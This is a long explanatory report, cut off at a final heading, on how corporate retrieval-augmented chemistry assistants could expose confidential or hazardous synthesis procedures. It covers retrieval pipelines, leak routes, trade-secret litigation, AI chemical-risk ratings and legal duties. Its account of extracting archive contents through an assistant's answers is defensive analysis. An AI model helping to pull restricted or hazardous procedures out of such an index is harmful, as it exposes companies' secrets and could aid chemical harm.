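# Retrieval-augmented chemistry assistants and the risk of exposing confidential synthesis procedures

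## What a retrieval-augmented chemistry assistant is and what a synthesis procedure contains

A chemistry assistant is a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, connected to chemical documents and often to chemistry programs. Chemists can ask it questions in ordinary language. Many company versions use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves relevant documents from a searchable collection, called the index, and the model writes its answer from them. In a chemical or pharmaceutical company, the index may hold decades of synthesis procedures. These are written records of how chemists made a compound, including the materials, amounts, conditions, work-up (the steps that separate the product from the reaction mixture) and purification.

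Companies build these assistants because their chemists struggle to find colleagues' past work. The consultancy Enterprise Knowledge reports that regulatory staff and development chemists at one unnamed drug company spent dozens of hours searching hundreds of thousands of documents for old experiments, using a tool that needed exact keywords. An assistant removes that obstacle for everyone who can log in, including people who shouldn't have the document. A competitor can then get the results of years of process development in a few paragraphs of text. Some procedures are also dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and an answer that gives a substantially complete procedure for a dangerous substance is a hazardous release. Public evidence on leaks from chemistry assistants is thin, so defenders have to draw heavily on other fields.

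### One question, followed through the system

In an invented but ordinary case, a chemist at a dye maker wants to know how a now-retired colleague raised the yield of a common dye intermediate, a compound the plant makes on the way to the finished dye. The answer is in a report from 2009.

*Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives an unusually full public description of PRINCE, a system Bayer built with the consultancy Thoughtworks. PRINCE covers reports of preclinical safety studies, not synthesis, but a similar system could process and retrieve a dye report in much the same way.

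Bayer's pipeline copies documents long before anyone asks a question. It gathers the PDFs, some of them decades-old scans, in a central cloud store, extracts their text into structured files, and splits that text into passages, which the index stores and retrieves as single units. Software then labels each passage with details such as the study number and the compound. The 2009 report would by now exist as an archive file, a cloud copy, an extracted text and a set of passages. The archive file's access rules protect the other three only if somebody has recreated them there.

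*Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (Amiri and Bocklitz, 2025) tested passage lengths from 128 to 512 tokens (word fragments, so very roughly 100 to 400 English words) on 952 questions drawn from 151 chemistry preprints. The shortest passages did badly in most settings, and the gains levelled off at medium to large sizes. One reason to avoid short passages is that they can split the evidence. But longer passages, while helping honest chemists, also reveal more of a procedure with each retrieval.

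Next, an embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search then becomes arithmetic. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding p, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Amiri and Bocklitz screened 41 embedding models and found that general models tuned for retrieval beat models pretrained on chemical or scientific text. The leading families (E5, BGE and Nomic) are free to download, so a company can run them on its own machines. A company that rents an embedding service instead sends the supplier every passage in the archive before anyone asks a question. Embedding the passages doesn't hide their contents, because the index keeps the readable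 text next to the numbers for the model to use later.

When the chemist types a question, a language model in PRINCE picks out keywords and a filter, such as a study number, while a smaller model rewrites the question in five ways to catch reports that use other words. Each version runs against the index as a combined search, with a weight of 0.7 on similarity of meaning and 0.3 on matching keywords. About twenty passages remain, and a reranking model scores each against the original question and keeps seven. Every model in this chain receives the question, which can itself be confidential. For example, asking why the yield drops in the large reactor reveals that it drops.

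The software then combines the seven passages, the question and some instructions into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model that will write the answer. If that model runs on another organization's computers, confidential text leaves the company at this step. Bayer uses internal platforms to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as open-source models. If a model keeps failing after a few retries, the system switches to one from a different provider, so the same seven passages may go to two providers.

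The answer includes citations. A PRINCE user can hover over a sentence to see the source document, the page number and the exact quotation that supports it. This is excellent for checking a yield, but it also shows the company's own text word for word, whereas a summary might have obscured the details.

PRINCE saves the state of the work in one database after each logical step and stores logs, intermediate steps and citations in another. A monitoring tool called Langfuse holds detailed traces of all live traffic, which a daily job uses to score real conversations. These records are sensible engineering and hard to do without in a regulated industry. But if a company later removes the 2009 report from the index, the paragraphs copied from it remain in the logs.

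### The anatomy of a synthesis procedure

The chemist's question poses no risk to public safety, but it is commercially sensitive because it is about the part of the record that competitors can't read anywhere else.

Journals and patents present a reaction as a scheme, with starting materials on the left, the product on the right, reagents and conditions over the arrow, and a yield. Reaction databases add some structure, and *Chemoinformatics-based enumeration of chemical libraries* describes their records as covering reagents, products, stoichiometry (the proportions in which substances react), yield, selectivity and conditions. This is plenty for planning a route on paper but far less than a plant needs.

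The public record is a selection of successes. According to *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, Reaxys, one of the main commercial databases, typically keeps only the highest-yielding conditions from each publication. In the paper's example, chemists had tried several other catalysts with yields between 79% and 92%, but none of those runs appear in the data. Runs that failed outright are even less likely to appear.

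Published procedures can omit many runs, even for one well-behaved reaction. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* recounts how the chemist Abigail Doyle and co-workers used an optimisation program on a reaction common in drug development, which gave a 60% yield under the standard conditions at Bristol Myers Squibb. Seven adjustable parameters made 180,000 possible combinations. After four rounds of ten experiments, the program found three sets of conditions with yields of 99%. A published scheme would reduce the forty notebook entries to one arrow, but a competitor could learn from most of those entries which conditions not to try. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (2025) treats electronic notebooks as the natural place to connect an assistant because researchers already document their plans, results and observations there.

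A synthesis procedure also depends on scale. *Paradigm shift in synthesis planning* (Genheden, 2024) contrasts two kinds of chemistry at the drug maker AstraZeneca. Medicinal chemists make thousands of molecules per project, in amounts from under 0.005 grams up to 50 grams, and care most about speed. Process chemists take over at around 50 grams and have to deliver large quantities of one molecule. A reaction that works in a flask can go wrong in a tank, because a large volume loses heat more slowly and takes longer to mix, which gives unwanted side reactions time to run. Scale-up reports record how chemists dealt with these problems, including the order and pace of the additions, the equipment, the batches that went wrong and the changes that fixed them.

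Process chemists also spend much of their time dealing with impurities. A good procedure lists the by-products, their usual levels, and the step that removes each one. If a batch comes out the wrong colour, a chemist can use this list to trace the cause, which would otherwise require a research project.

The details of the process are usually the secret part because the rest is hard to hide. A competitor can buy a dye and determine its structure with standard instruments, but the process leaves few traces in the product apart from some telltale impurities. A patent discloses a workable route, but later refinements often stay in company files, where the law protects them only as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

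### Why companies retrieve instead of training a model on their records

A company could put its records into the model itself by continuing the model's training on them. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction* (Exler, Raimann and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on specialist text as a common approach.

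The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Chemistry* (2026) gives the standard case for retrieval, which is that a model on its own depends on fixed training data, invents facts, and gives the reader no way to trace an answer. An index can take in new reports every day, as PRINCE's does, and an answer built from passages can cite them. Retrieval also makes it easier to replace the model, which may matter more in practice because models go out of date fast. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that AstraZeneca's assistant moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to GPT-4o, with GPT-5 next, and that each change took at least a week of adjusting instructions and testing. A company that had trained its model on its archive would also have to repeat that training.

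Retrieval has an advantage over fine-tuning for confidentiality. Passages carry labels, so the search can skip those a given user may not see, and an administrator can delete a document from the index. Information in a fine-tuned model's weights can't be filtered or deleted this way, and every user queries the same weights. The disadvantage of retrieval is that readable company text passes through the system with every question. A supplier's promise never to train on customer data, which appears in most sales material, doesn't address that problem.

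*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChemRAG-Bench, a test of how much retrieval improves a model's answers. The test has 1,932 questions from four existing collections. About a quarter are college chemistry and textbook calculations, and the rest are closer to practice: predicting a product, a solvent or a yield, designing a molecule to fit a description, or working backwards from a target molecule to its starting materials. The retrieval index held roughly 100 million snippets from six public sources, including the PubChem database, US patents, research papers and Wikipedia. Eight models answered the questions unaided, then again with the five best snippets placed before each question.

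Retrieval raised the average score by 17.4% in relative terms; GPT-4o, for example, went from 41.96 to 50.74. But the score of ChemLLM, a model built for chemistry, fell by 12.6%, and that of a small DeepSeek model barely changed. The largest models gained nothing on college chemistry, probably because, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, they had already learned the material in training.

Patents are the most relevant source for a company because they are the closest public equivalent to its own procedures. The team tested GPT-3.5 with each source separately. It averaged 29.58 without retrieval, 37.99 at best with the whole combined index, and 40.31 with patents alone, although patents supplied only 143,000 snippets, well under one percent of the total. Some of this gain may be simple look-up, since test questions about reactions often come from patent data, but look-up is exactly what the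 dye chemist wants. The models tested are now old and every source was public, so the 17.4% figure does not predict the result for a private archive and a 2026 model. Retrieval would probably still help, because public training data does not contain the 2009 report. The benchmark measures only usefulness, and retrieved text may also change how often a model refuses hazardous requests.

### From ChemCrow and Coscientist to company assistants

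Accounts of the field tend to start with two research systems from 2023. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. According to He and colleagues, its developers used it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. Coscientist, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), gave GPT-4 internet and documentation search, code execution, and access to laboratory automation. Much of what was new in both systems was the agent harness, meaning the instructions, tools and software around a language model that let it work as an assistant that acts in steps.

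Industry also developed such assistants early. BASF's *Putting AI to work* dates the first version of QKnows, a chatbot for the company's research knowledge, to April 2023, the same month the ChemCrow preprint came out. QKnows now searches scientific literature, patents and BASF's own research reports together, more than 400 million documents in all, most of them presumably public. At a press briefing (BASF, 2025), the company's head of group research, Christoph Wegner, said of the system: "This clearly gives us a competitive advantage."

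AstraZeneca's assistant, ChatInvent, grew out of a prototype inspired by ChemCrow and Coscientist. *Beyond SMILES* (2026) describes a 13-month deployment with access to institutional databases. As of August 2026, a supervisor agent passes each request to one or more of four specialised agents (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*). The synthesis agent has two tools, AiZynthFinder, which proposes routes to a molecule, and PrecedentFinder, which searches reaction databases for similar transformations. ChatInvent therefore works mostly with reaction records and calculations. QKnows is closer to the system in the dye example because it uses internal research reports.

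Covestro, the German polymer maker, is a third case. *Generative AI for R&D*, by the supplier Cardinal Peak, describes a "Digital Chemist" that answers from 30 years of PDFs, spreadsheets and Word files on thousands of formulations. Cardinal Peak says the tool halved research time but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Covestro's annual report for 2025 confirms the outline, stating that specialised language models let researchers retrieve information from internal documentation, historical data and research findings.

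Jinfo's *How BASF puts knowledge at the centre of innovation* recommends that other companies start with internal content, where they already control the rights, while they negotiate access to the full text of outside sources. This is sound copyright advice, but it deserves more suspicion than it seems to get, because it puts the most confidential documents into the index first, when the company has the least experience of running one.

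### Three ways out

A procedure can leak without any attack if an authorised user sees too much. For example, a sales manager asks about a product, and the search returns the process report because it is the best match. Cardinal Peak says that Covestro's assistant respects existing file permissions. That is the right rule, but any mistakes in those permissions carry over to the assistant. By the vendor's account, nobody could find anything on the drives before, so bad search used to protect files by accident. A filter like PRINCE's can't replace permissions either, because it takes the study number from the user's question and is meant to make results relevant. Sharing makes the problem harder. Covestro's general assistant, CoVA, supports about 3,000 employees daily, and since 2025 teams in all corporate functions have been able to build assistants without programming and share them. If a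 process chemist builds one on a project folder and shares it with another department, that department gets access to the folder's contents unless the system checks the reader's rights at every question.

Extraction is the deliberate use of the assistant's answers to recover more of the index than the user is meant to have. The person doing it might be an insider about to change employers or an outsider with a stolen account. Each question may look like normal work, so extraction may be detectable only from the pattern of questions over days or weeks, if at all. Unlike someone stealing files directly, a person using the assistant can ask for information without knowing which file contains it, and citations with exact quotations remove the need to reconstruct the wording. Someone seeking a dangerous procedure could use the same method, or could be an authorised user who asks one direct question.

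In the remaining case, the users do nothing wrong, but a supplier or a connected service receives the text. The most obvious recipient is the company running the model, and descriptions of where a model runs need careful reading. He and colleagues call the models behind AstraZeneca's prototype "on-premises", yet the ones they list include GPT-4o through Azure OpenAI, which is a Microsoft cloud service. Other outsiders may work on the archive itself. CAS, the organisation behind the SciFinder database, built a system for one company that curates and connects its internal research data, and the University of Utah offers to build chatbots that retrieve synthesis outcomes from a client's old reports. Data can also leave through search features. *Chemotion ELN* presents an open-source laboratory notebook for academic chemists that can send structure searches to SciFinder and automatically check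 whether a molecule already appears in PubChem, a public database. These features save time in a university, but in a company the structure of an unpublished molecule may itself be the secret, and such a search sends it to an outside server even if the procedure is never shared.

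## Judging what a leaked procedure is worth to a competitor and to someone planning harm

How much a leak matters depends on who ends up with the procedure. It saves a competitor development work, and it gives someone planning harm whatever information the procedure adds to what is already public. A company should assess these two risks separately for each record, preferably with different people, because a process chemist who can say how long a rival would need to reinvent a dye process may know nothing about chemical weapons. A single "sensitivity" grade combines the two assessments, so the person configuring the assistant can't tell which risk a high grade refers to.

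### What a competitor saves

Some of the most detailed recent public figures come from a lawsuit that did not involve AI. In December 2021, the chemical company Arxada agreed to buy Enviro Tech, a Californian maker of cleaning and water-treatment products, for $450 million. The founder, Michael Harvey, and his nephews Phil and Aaron stayed on as employees. In January 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that all three had taken Enviro Tech's trade secrets and used them in a competing business, Capacity Chemical. In *Appellee’s Answering Brief*, Arxada's lawyers, Duffy, Baime and colleagues (2026), count more than 25,000 stolen documents, including over 1,000 formulas.

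The formulas are recipes for blending existing chemicals, so they are simpler than most synthesis procedures. Harvey agreed at trial that "any high schooler could create the formulas", and the company's chemists used a published set of formula books as starting points. But the court found the books less precise than the company's own sheets, which gave percentages to two decimal places. Some sheets also had notes on the mixing order, the length of each step and what to be careful about. The chemists had worked out these details by repeatedly modifying and testing the formulas.

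The court also found value in collections of public material. Anyone could get Enviro Tech's product labels and safety data sheets, but the company had organised thousands of them and cross-referenced them with its customers and suppliers, which would have taken a rival a long time. A chemistry assistant's index is the same kind of collection, and the assistant cross-references it on request. This should worry anyone who runs such an assistant, because records that look worthless individually may be valuable together.

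The court put the owner's lost profits at $0.9 million, a figure from the defendants' own expert, and the development costs that Capacity had avoided at $24.2 million, about 27 times as much. A company that judges its secrets by the sales it would lose may therefore badly underestimate what they are worth to a thief. The court added another $25.1 million, the sum of those two amounts, in exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing. Legal fees and costs of about $9 million, plus interest, brought the judgment to nearly $69.2 million, the figure in Law360's *Ex-Chemical Co. Owner Fights $69.2M Trade Secrets Award*. That total is a poor guide to what the formulas were worth because well over half of it is punishment, fees and interest.

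Even the $24.2 million is in dispute. Two Enviro Tech employees estimated how many hours each formula would take to develop and bring to market. Arxada's expert, a former research scientist at Dow Chemical, reviewed their estimates and multiplied the hours by labour costs. He left out equipment and other capital spending and valued only some of the stolen secrets, so the court called his method conservative.

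The Harveys' lawyers, Taylor, Neff and colleagues (2026), call the result a windfall in *Appellants’ Corrected Opening Brief*. Arxada still has its formulas and sells the products, and they argue that the full cost of recreating a secret is the right measure only when publication has destroyed the secret. They borrow an image from a judge in an earlier case, in which a thief who leaves the owner the goose owes only for the golden eggs. They say Arxada should get at most $900,000. They also dispute the estimated hours, noting that the two employees consulted no documents and that one of them described the imaginary worker behind the estimate as "a magic, unicorn person". They say the estimate implies 98 years of work, and that Capacity did not take that long to build up its products. The defendants have since argued that the calculation covered 891 formulas, of which only 44 appeared in Capacity's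 database with the same name and ingredients.

Duffy and colleagues reply that the law can measure a secret by its value to the person who took it, including the development costs that person avoided. They say Enviro Tech had no documents recording how long a formula took to develop, so the developers' experience was the best evidence available. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the appeal on 28 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

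Whatever the court decides about damages, Arxada's measure is the more useful one for a company trying to set up access rules, because nobody can know in advance which 44 formulas a thief will use. The 98 years also sound sillier than they are. That is ten people working for a decade, which isn't strange for 891 products. The real weakness is that the estimate assumes a company building everything from scratch, while a competent rival learns from each formula and has the public books to start from. An estimate for an archive should therefore subtract what the rival could do anyway:

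saving = (hours from public sources − hours with the procedure) × cost per hour

Suppose a rival dye maker would need 2,000 hours to match a process starting from the patent, but 300 hours with the internal report. At $120 an hour, having the report would save the rival $204,000. These numbers are invented, and real estimates will be rough, as Enviro Tech's 891 formulas show. The avoided costs average about $27,000 per formula, but Harvey, while still an employee, had suggested selling some low-margin formulas for $5,000 each.

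Companies should also estimate the value of each record separately. In *Trinseo v. Harper* (Ramirez, 2026), a US appeals court upheld a decision to cancel the more than $75 million that a jury had awarded the plastics maker Trinseo. According to Mondaq, Trinseo had valued ten trade secrets as one bundle, and the jury did not find that the defendants had misappropriated all ten. Nobody could then say what the misappropriated ones were worth. *Justices Asked To Revive $77M In Trade Secret Damages* (Weld, 2026) reports that Trinseo asked the US Supreme Court in June 2026 to restore the award. A company that logs development hours during the work will have better evidence than either Arxada or Trinseo had, and it can use the same log to decide which records need the tightest access controls.

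### What a procedure adds for someone planning harm

Development cost is no help here, since a procedure that took a week to work out could be very dangerous. The useful comparison is between two chances of success:

added risk = P(success with public sources and the procedure) − P(success with public sources alone)

Success requires materials, equipment, skill and avoiding detection, and a written procedure mostly helps with skill. A person who can't get the materials has close to no chance of success with or without the procedure. An experienced chemist with a laboratory may have similar chances either way, because they can work from the literature and fix what goes wrong. The procedure should make the most difference for people with enough training to follow detailed instructions but not enough to fix a synthesis that fails.

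Some people conclude that a leak from an industrial archive gives someone planning harm almost nothing new. Much hazardous chemistry has been in the open literature for decades, and anyone able to carry out an industrial procedure could probably find an equivalent there. Industrial records are also written for plant staff, who have particular reactors, an analytical laboratory and colleagues who know the process, so large parts of a scale-up report would be useless to someone working alone.

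The opposing view is that industrial records contain what public sources leave out, especially the failed runs and the changes that fixed them. The Enviro Tech case supports this for harmless products, because the company's chemists still had to do a lot of work to turn formulas from public books into a product that worked.

A tested record also has an advantage over text from a language model. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* reports results for Ministral-8B, a small general-purpose model, on 100 chemical tasks, with implausible reactions at a rate of 68.4%, chemically impossible structures at 42.3% and invented references at 36.8%. A trained chemist would catch many of these errors, but a beginner couldn't tell the good answers from the bad ones. A beginner with a company procedure doesn't have to, because somebody has already run it. Ministral-8B was a weak model even in 2025,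 and today's best models are far more capable, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

The claim that everything is already available seems right for most records and most people. It is weakest for a partly trained person, who might not find the information, recognise it as reliable or know how to use it. An assistant helps with all three steps and answers follow-up questions. However, the detail in industrial records is mostly about industrial concerns such as cost, purity and consistency between batches, and someone planning harm may not care about any of them. No public experiment appears to have compared people working from industrial records with people working from the literature, so a company has to make this judgement for its own records with the help of a chemist who understands the hazards.

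### What the assessments of AI and chemical weapons measured

The best-known early warning came in 2022 from a group using MegaSyn, a program that designs new drug molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, describes how the group changed the program's scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the program produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted to be more toxic.

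Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. The study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but not how toxic the new structures really were or whether anyone could make them. The tool produced structures without procedures, though people often cite the study as proof that AI can supply chemical weapons. A company's archive consists of procedures, so the study is little help in judging what a leak from it would add.

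ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological and chemical risk. The rating means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but it applied the rating and the associated safeguards anyway.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported on 18 models from several countries. Its chemical test measured the models' knowledge of and reasoning about hazardous chemicals, and how often they refused inappropriate requests. For biological and chemical risks together, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its "yellow zone", where developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. It said firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling. A test like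 this scores written answers, so it can't show whether a person with those answers could obtain materials or make anything work.

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, a category that concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5 the same way but does not place it in the next category, CB-2. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it noted uncertainty in that judgment.

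MCNAIR's outside review of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, explains these categories. At CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. At CB-2, it can stand in for expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. The reviewers asked Anthropic for new CB-2 tests, more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments.

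A developer that "treats" a model as belonging to one of these categories can be doing so as a precaution. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the June release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. The ratings also cover chemistry and biology together, and some of the evidence behind them is biological. In the newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, the model has to design RNA sequences, and the changelog of the June card mentions VCT, a virology test, among the CB-1 evaluations. A CB-1 rating therefore shows that a developer is worried about known weapons in general, but it doesn't measure the risk for chemistry specifically.

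These ratings have opposite implications for a company with a synthesis archive. If a public model can already help people with basic training, a leaked procedure adds less to what they could do without it. But the company's assistant may use the same model, and connecting it to tested records supplies details the model would otherwise have to predict. The ratings don't measure that combination, so a company can't find the risk of its own archive in a system card, even one for the exact model it uses.

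### Why the two values diverge

Enviro Tech's cleaning formulas were worth millions to a rival but, as far as the case shows, useless to anyone planning harm. This is normal in industry, because most secrets concern dyes, coatings, drugs and detergents, and are valuable because they offer a better yield or a cheaper step. A company may also hold records of dangerous chemistry that its competitors have known for fifty years. No court would award much for the loss of those records, and the company may not have thought to mark them confidential.

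A trade secret loses value when rivals catch up or the product goes off the market, so a company can relax restrictions on a process it abandoned in the 1990s. But a hazardous procedure of the same age is still just as useful to someone planning harm, so old records need a hazard check even when the commercial staff have lost interest in them.

Each additional procedure saves a competitor more work, and Arxada's expert put a separate value on each formula the Harveys took. For someone planning harm, one complete procedure may be enough, and a hundred more would add little. A weekly limit on how many records a user can retrieve is therefore a sensible defence against competitors but a poor one against hazardous requests.

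A company can recover some of its commercial losses. Arxada has a judgment and an injunction, even if the appeal reduces the money. Nothing comparable can undo a poisoning. A company can therefore reasonably accept a small, steady risk of commercial leaks in return for an assistant that its chemists find useful, but refuse the same risk for the few records that could contribute to mass harm.

### An illustrative company

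Fennmoor Chemicals is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative. Its archive holds 20,000 synthesis procedures, and 300 people ask its chemistry assistant a total of 1,000 questions a day. One team has reviewed the archive for commercial secrecy and another for hazard, and their answers divide the procedures into four groups.

| Group | Procedures | Who gains from a leak | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
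| Secret only | 2,970 | Competitors | Access by project, checked at every question |
| Hazardous only | 120 | People planning harm | Checks on questions and answers, whoever is asking |
| Both | 30 | Either | Keep out of the general index |
| Neither | 16,880 | Hardly anyone, unless they take thousands | Open to all 300 users, with limits on bulk retrieval |

Fennmoor has 3,000 secret procedures and 150 hazardous ones, and only 30 are both. If it protected only its trade secrets, 120 hazardous procedures, or 80%, would stay open to every user, and if it screened only for hazards, 99% of its secrets would be unprotected. Restricting everything would also block access to 16,880 ordinary procedures, 84% of the archive, and its chemists would go back to asking retired colleagues.

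For procedures that are confidential but not hazardous, access should depend mainly on who is asking. A chemist on the project should get the complete answer, including every temperature and failed batch, because that is why the company bought the assistant. Those records should be closed to chemists on other projects. Hazard screening would only add false alarms.

Permissions are not enough for the hazardous-only procedures, because a legitimate user may have bad intentions or an outsider may be using a legitimate account. The assistant also has to check what its answer contains. It should withhold a substantially complete procedure but still tell anyone who works near these substances how to handle them safely and what to do after an exposure. Hiding that the records exist would achieve little, since the basic chemistry is public.

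The 30 procedures in both groups are few enough for people to handle without an assistant. A chemist who needs one can ask a named colleague, who will want to know why. This takes Fennmoor a little extra time for 0.15% of its archive, and it means that a mistake in the assistant's permissions or screening can't release the records that matter most.

A ranking of its secrets would help Fennmoor set controls, because it could then apply its strictest project permissions to the few hundred procedures that would save a rival the most work. A total value would not help much with this. Fennmoor might still want one, and 3,000 secrets would be worth $81 million at Enviro Tech's disputed average of $27,000 each, or $15 million at Harvey's $5,000. The Trinseo ruling is a reason not to rely on such a total in court.

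These controls have to act on individual passages rather than whole questions. Suppose the assistant retrieves seven passages for each question, as Bayer's PRINCE does, and each comes from a procedure picked at random from the full archive. The chance that at least one comes from a secret procedure is 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68%, so a rule that refused any question touching a secret would block roughly 680 of the 1,000 questions a day. For hazardous procedures the chance is 1 − 0.9925⁷, or about 5%, which would block some 50 questions a day. Real searches return related passages, often several from one document, so the true numbers would be lower, but a blanket refusal would still stop a great deal of ordinary work. If the assistant instead gives the model only the passages the user is allowed to see, it can still answer most of those questions.

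## Trade-secret, export-control and chemical-weapons law that applies to the assistant

A company that has sorted its archive by value and hazard, as the fictional Fennmoor did, still doesn't know its legal duties, because most of them depend on facts that aren't in the procedures. Trade-secret law depends partly on who could read the record, export-control law on the reader's citizenship and location, and chemical-weapons law on what someone intended to do with the chemical.

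### What makes a procedure a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. Trade secrets under the act can include formulas, processes and procedures, if they meet two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

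The EU's directive of the same year, 2016/943, sets nearly the same conditions: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information is secret if, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. A process made entirely of textbook steps can therefore qualify if nobody outside knows the combination.

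In US federal cases, the owner has to prove all this. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies because the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant had to prove the secrets were easy to find out. The owner's burden may become harder to meet as AI improves. If a public model can propose the conditions that took a process chemist two years to find, a defendant will argue that anybody could have found them. The law firm Weil raises this problem in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, with the example of a YouTuber who produced a "chemically identical" recipe for Coca-Cola after a year of work on borrowed laboratory equipment. A recipe that takes a year to work out hardly seems easy to find, though one that takes an afternoon might. Records of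 failed runs would help an owner show that the answer was hard to find.

Owners also lose because they can't state what the secret is. In January 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled against a software company that claimed 14 trade secrets but gave only "cursory, high-level descriptions" of them, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). Capricorn's suit against the insurer GEICO failed at the Second Circuit for much the same reason, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025). A company that described its secret only as "our synthesis archive" would probably lose too. It would do better with a register that names, for each important process, the particular steps and settings that outsiders don't know.

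### The Second Circuit's ruling of 3 November 2026

Capricorn lost at summary judgment, after both sides had gathered evidence. Many cases end earlier, at the pleading stage, when a judge decides whether the complaint would be a valid claim if everything in it were true. An owner who suspects a leak often has little evidence at that point, because it is on the competitor's computers.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has revived SS&C Technologies' case against Arcesium, a rival in financial software. Brachmann (2026), in *Second Circuit Follows Third Circuit in Applying Broad 'Use' Definition*, reports that the court sent the claims back to the trial court, where a judge had dismissed them. Toren (2026), in *Second Circuit Clarifies DTSA Pleading Standards*, says the court also gave guidance that day on the definition of a trade secret. SS&C still has to prove its case, and after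 Capricorn, owners can't count on a vague description of a trade secret surviving to the end of a case.

The broad meaning of "use" may matter more to a chemical company. In *Oakwood Laboratories v. Thanoo* (2021), a drug-development dispute, the Third Circuit counted relying on a secret to speed up research as use. On that reading, a rival who learns from a leaked report which thirty experiments to skip has used the report, even if their finished process looks quite different.

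### "Reasonable" measures when the assistant can read every record

An assistant typically reads the archive through a service account that can open every file. This shouldn't destroy secrecy by itself, since backup software has the same access. Courts look at which people can retrieve the contents. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit wrote that the analysis for software like Turret's "will often focus on who is given access", and on confidentiality agreements. Crowell's *Second Circuit Reminds Practitioners That a Plausible Claim for Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2022) explains that Turret Labs lost because it hadn't shown that the software's users owed it a duty of confidentiality.

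Suppose that ten project chemists could open each of Fennmoor's secret procedures before the assistant was introduced, and that the assistant skips the permission check. Each procedure now has 300 possible readers. Fennmoor's legal position is much stronger if all 300 have signed confidentiality agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that the Fourth Circuit accepted such agreements as enough at the pleading stage in a software case, because what counts as reasonable protection depends on the secret and its context. Fennmoor would have a harder time at trial, because courts also consider whether access was limited to people who needed it. Its old folder permissions would help the other side by showing that the company knew who should see each record and then gave everyone else access.

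The law doesn't require perfect security, so an assistant that checks permissions for every question and fails once because of a bug would probably still meet the standard. Weil's lawyers suggest in Chambers that courts may come to expect more than passwords and confidentiality agreements from companies with public-facing models, including extraction tests, logs, narrow credentials and a record of how the company responded when a model revealed something it shouldn't have. An internal assistant has fewer potential attackers than a public one, but these precautions are cheap compared with the value of a process archive, so a company would have trouble justifying a decision to skip them.

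Contracts with outsiders have to last as long as the outsiders hold the data. Chambers cites *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices* (2024), in which the owner lost because the agreement no longer limited what the recipient could do with the information. The same could easily happen after a six-month trial with an AI supplier, if the confidentiality clause lapses while a copy of the index stays on the supplier's servers. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026), a court dismissed the claims of a woman who admitted developing her supposed secrets through ChatGPT. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, says she effectively conceded that she had taken no reasonable measures to protect them. A company whose contract binds the supplier to confidentiality is in a much better position than someone typing into a consumer chatbot, so the case doesn't show that every use of an outside model forfeits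 secrecy.

Some records in the archive are other people's secrets, such as a process that a partner disclosed for one joint project. If the assistant shows such a record to staff outside that project, the company may itself be breaking its duty of confidentiality.

People drafting an assistant's terms of use could easily miss a notice requirement in the DTSA. The Act protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and employers must mention this protection in any agreement that governs an employee's use of confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act. The omission could be expensive, since exemplary damages made up about a third of the Arxada award.

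### Whether permitted questions can be an improper means

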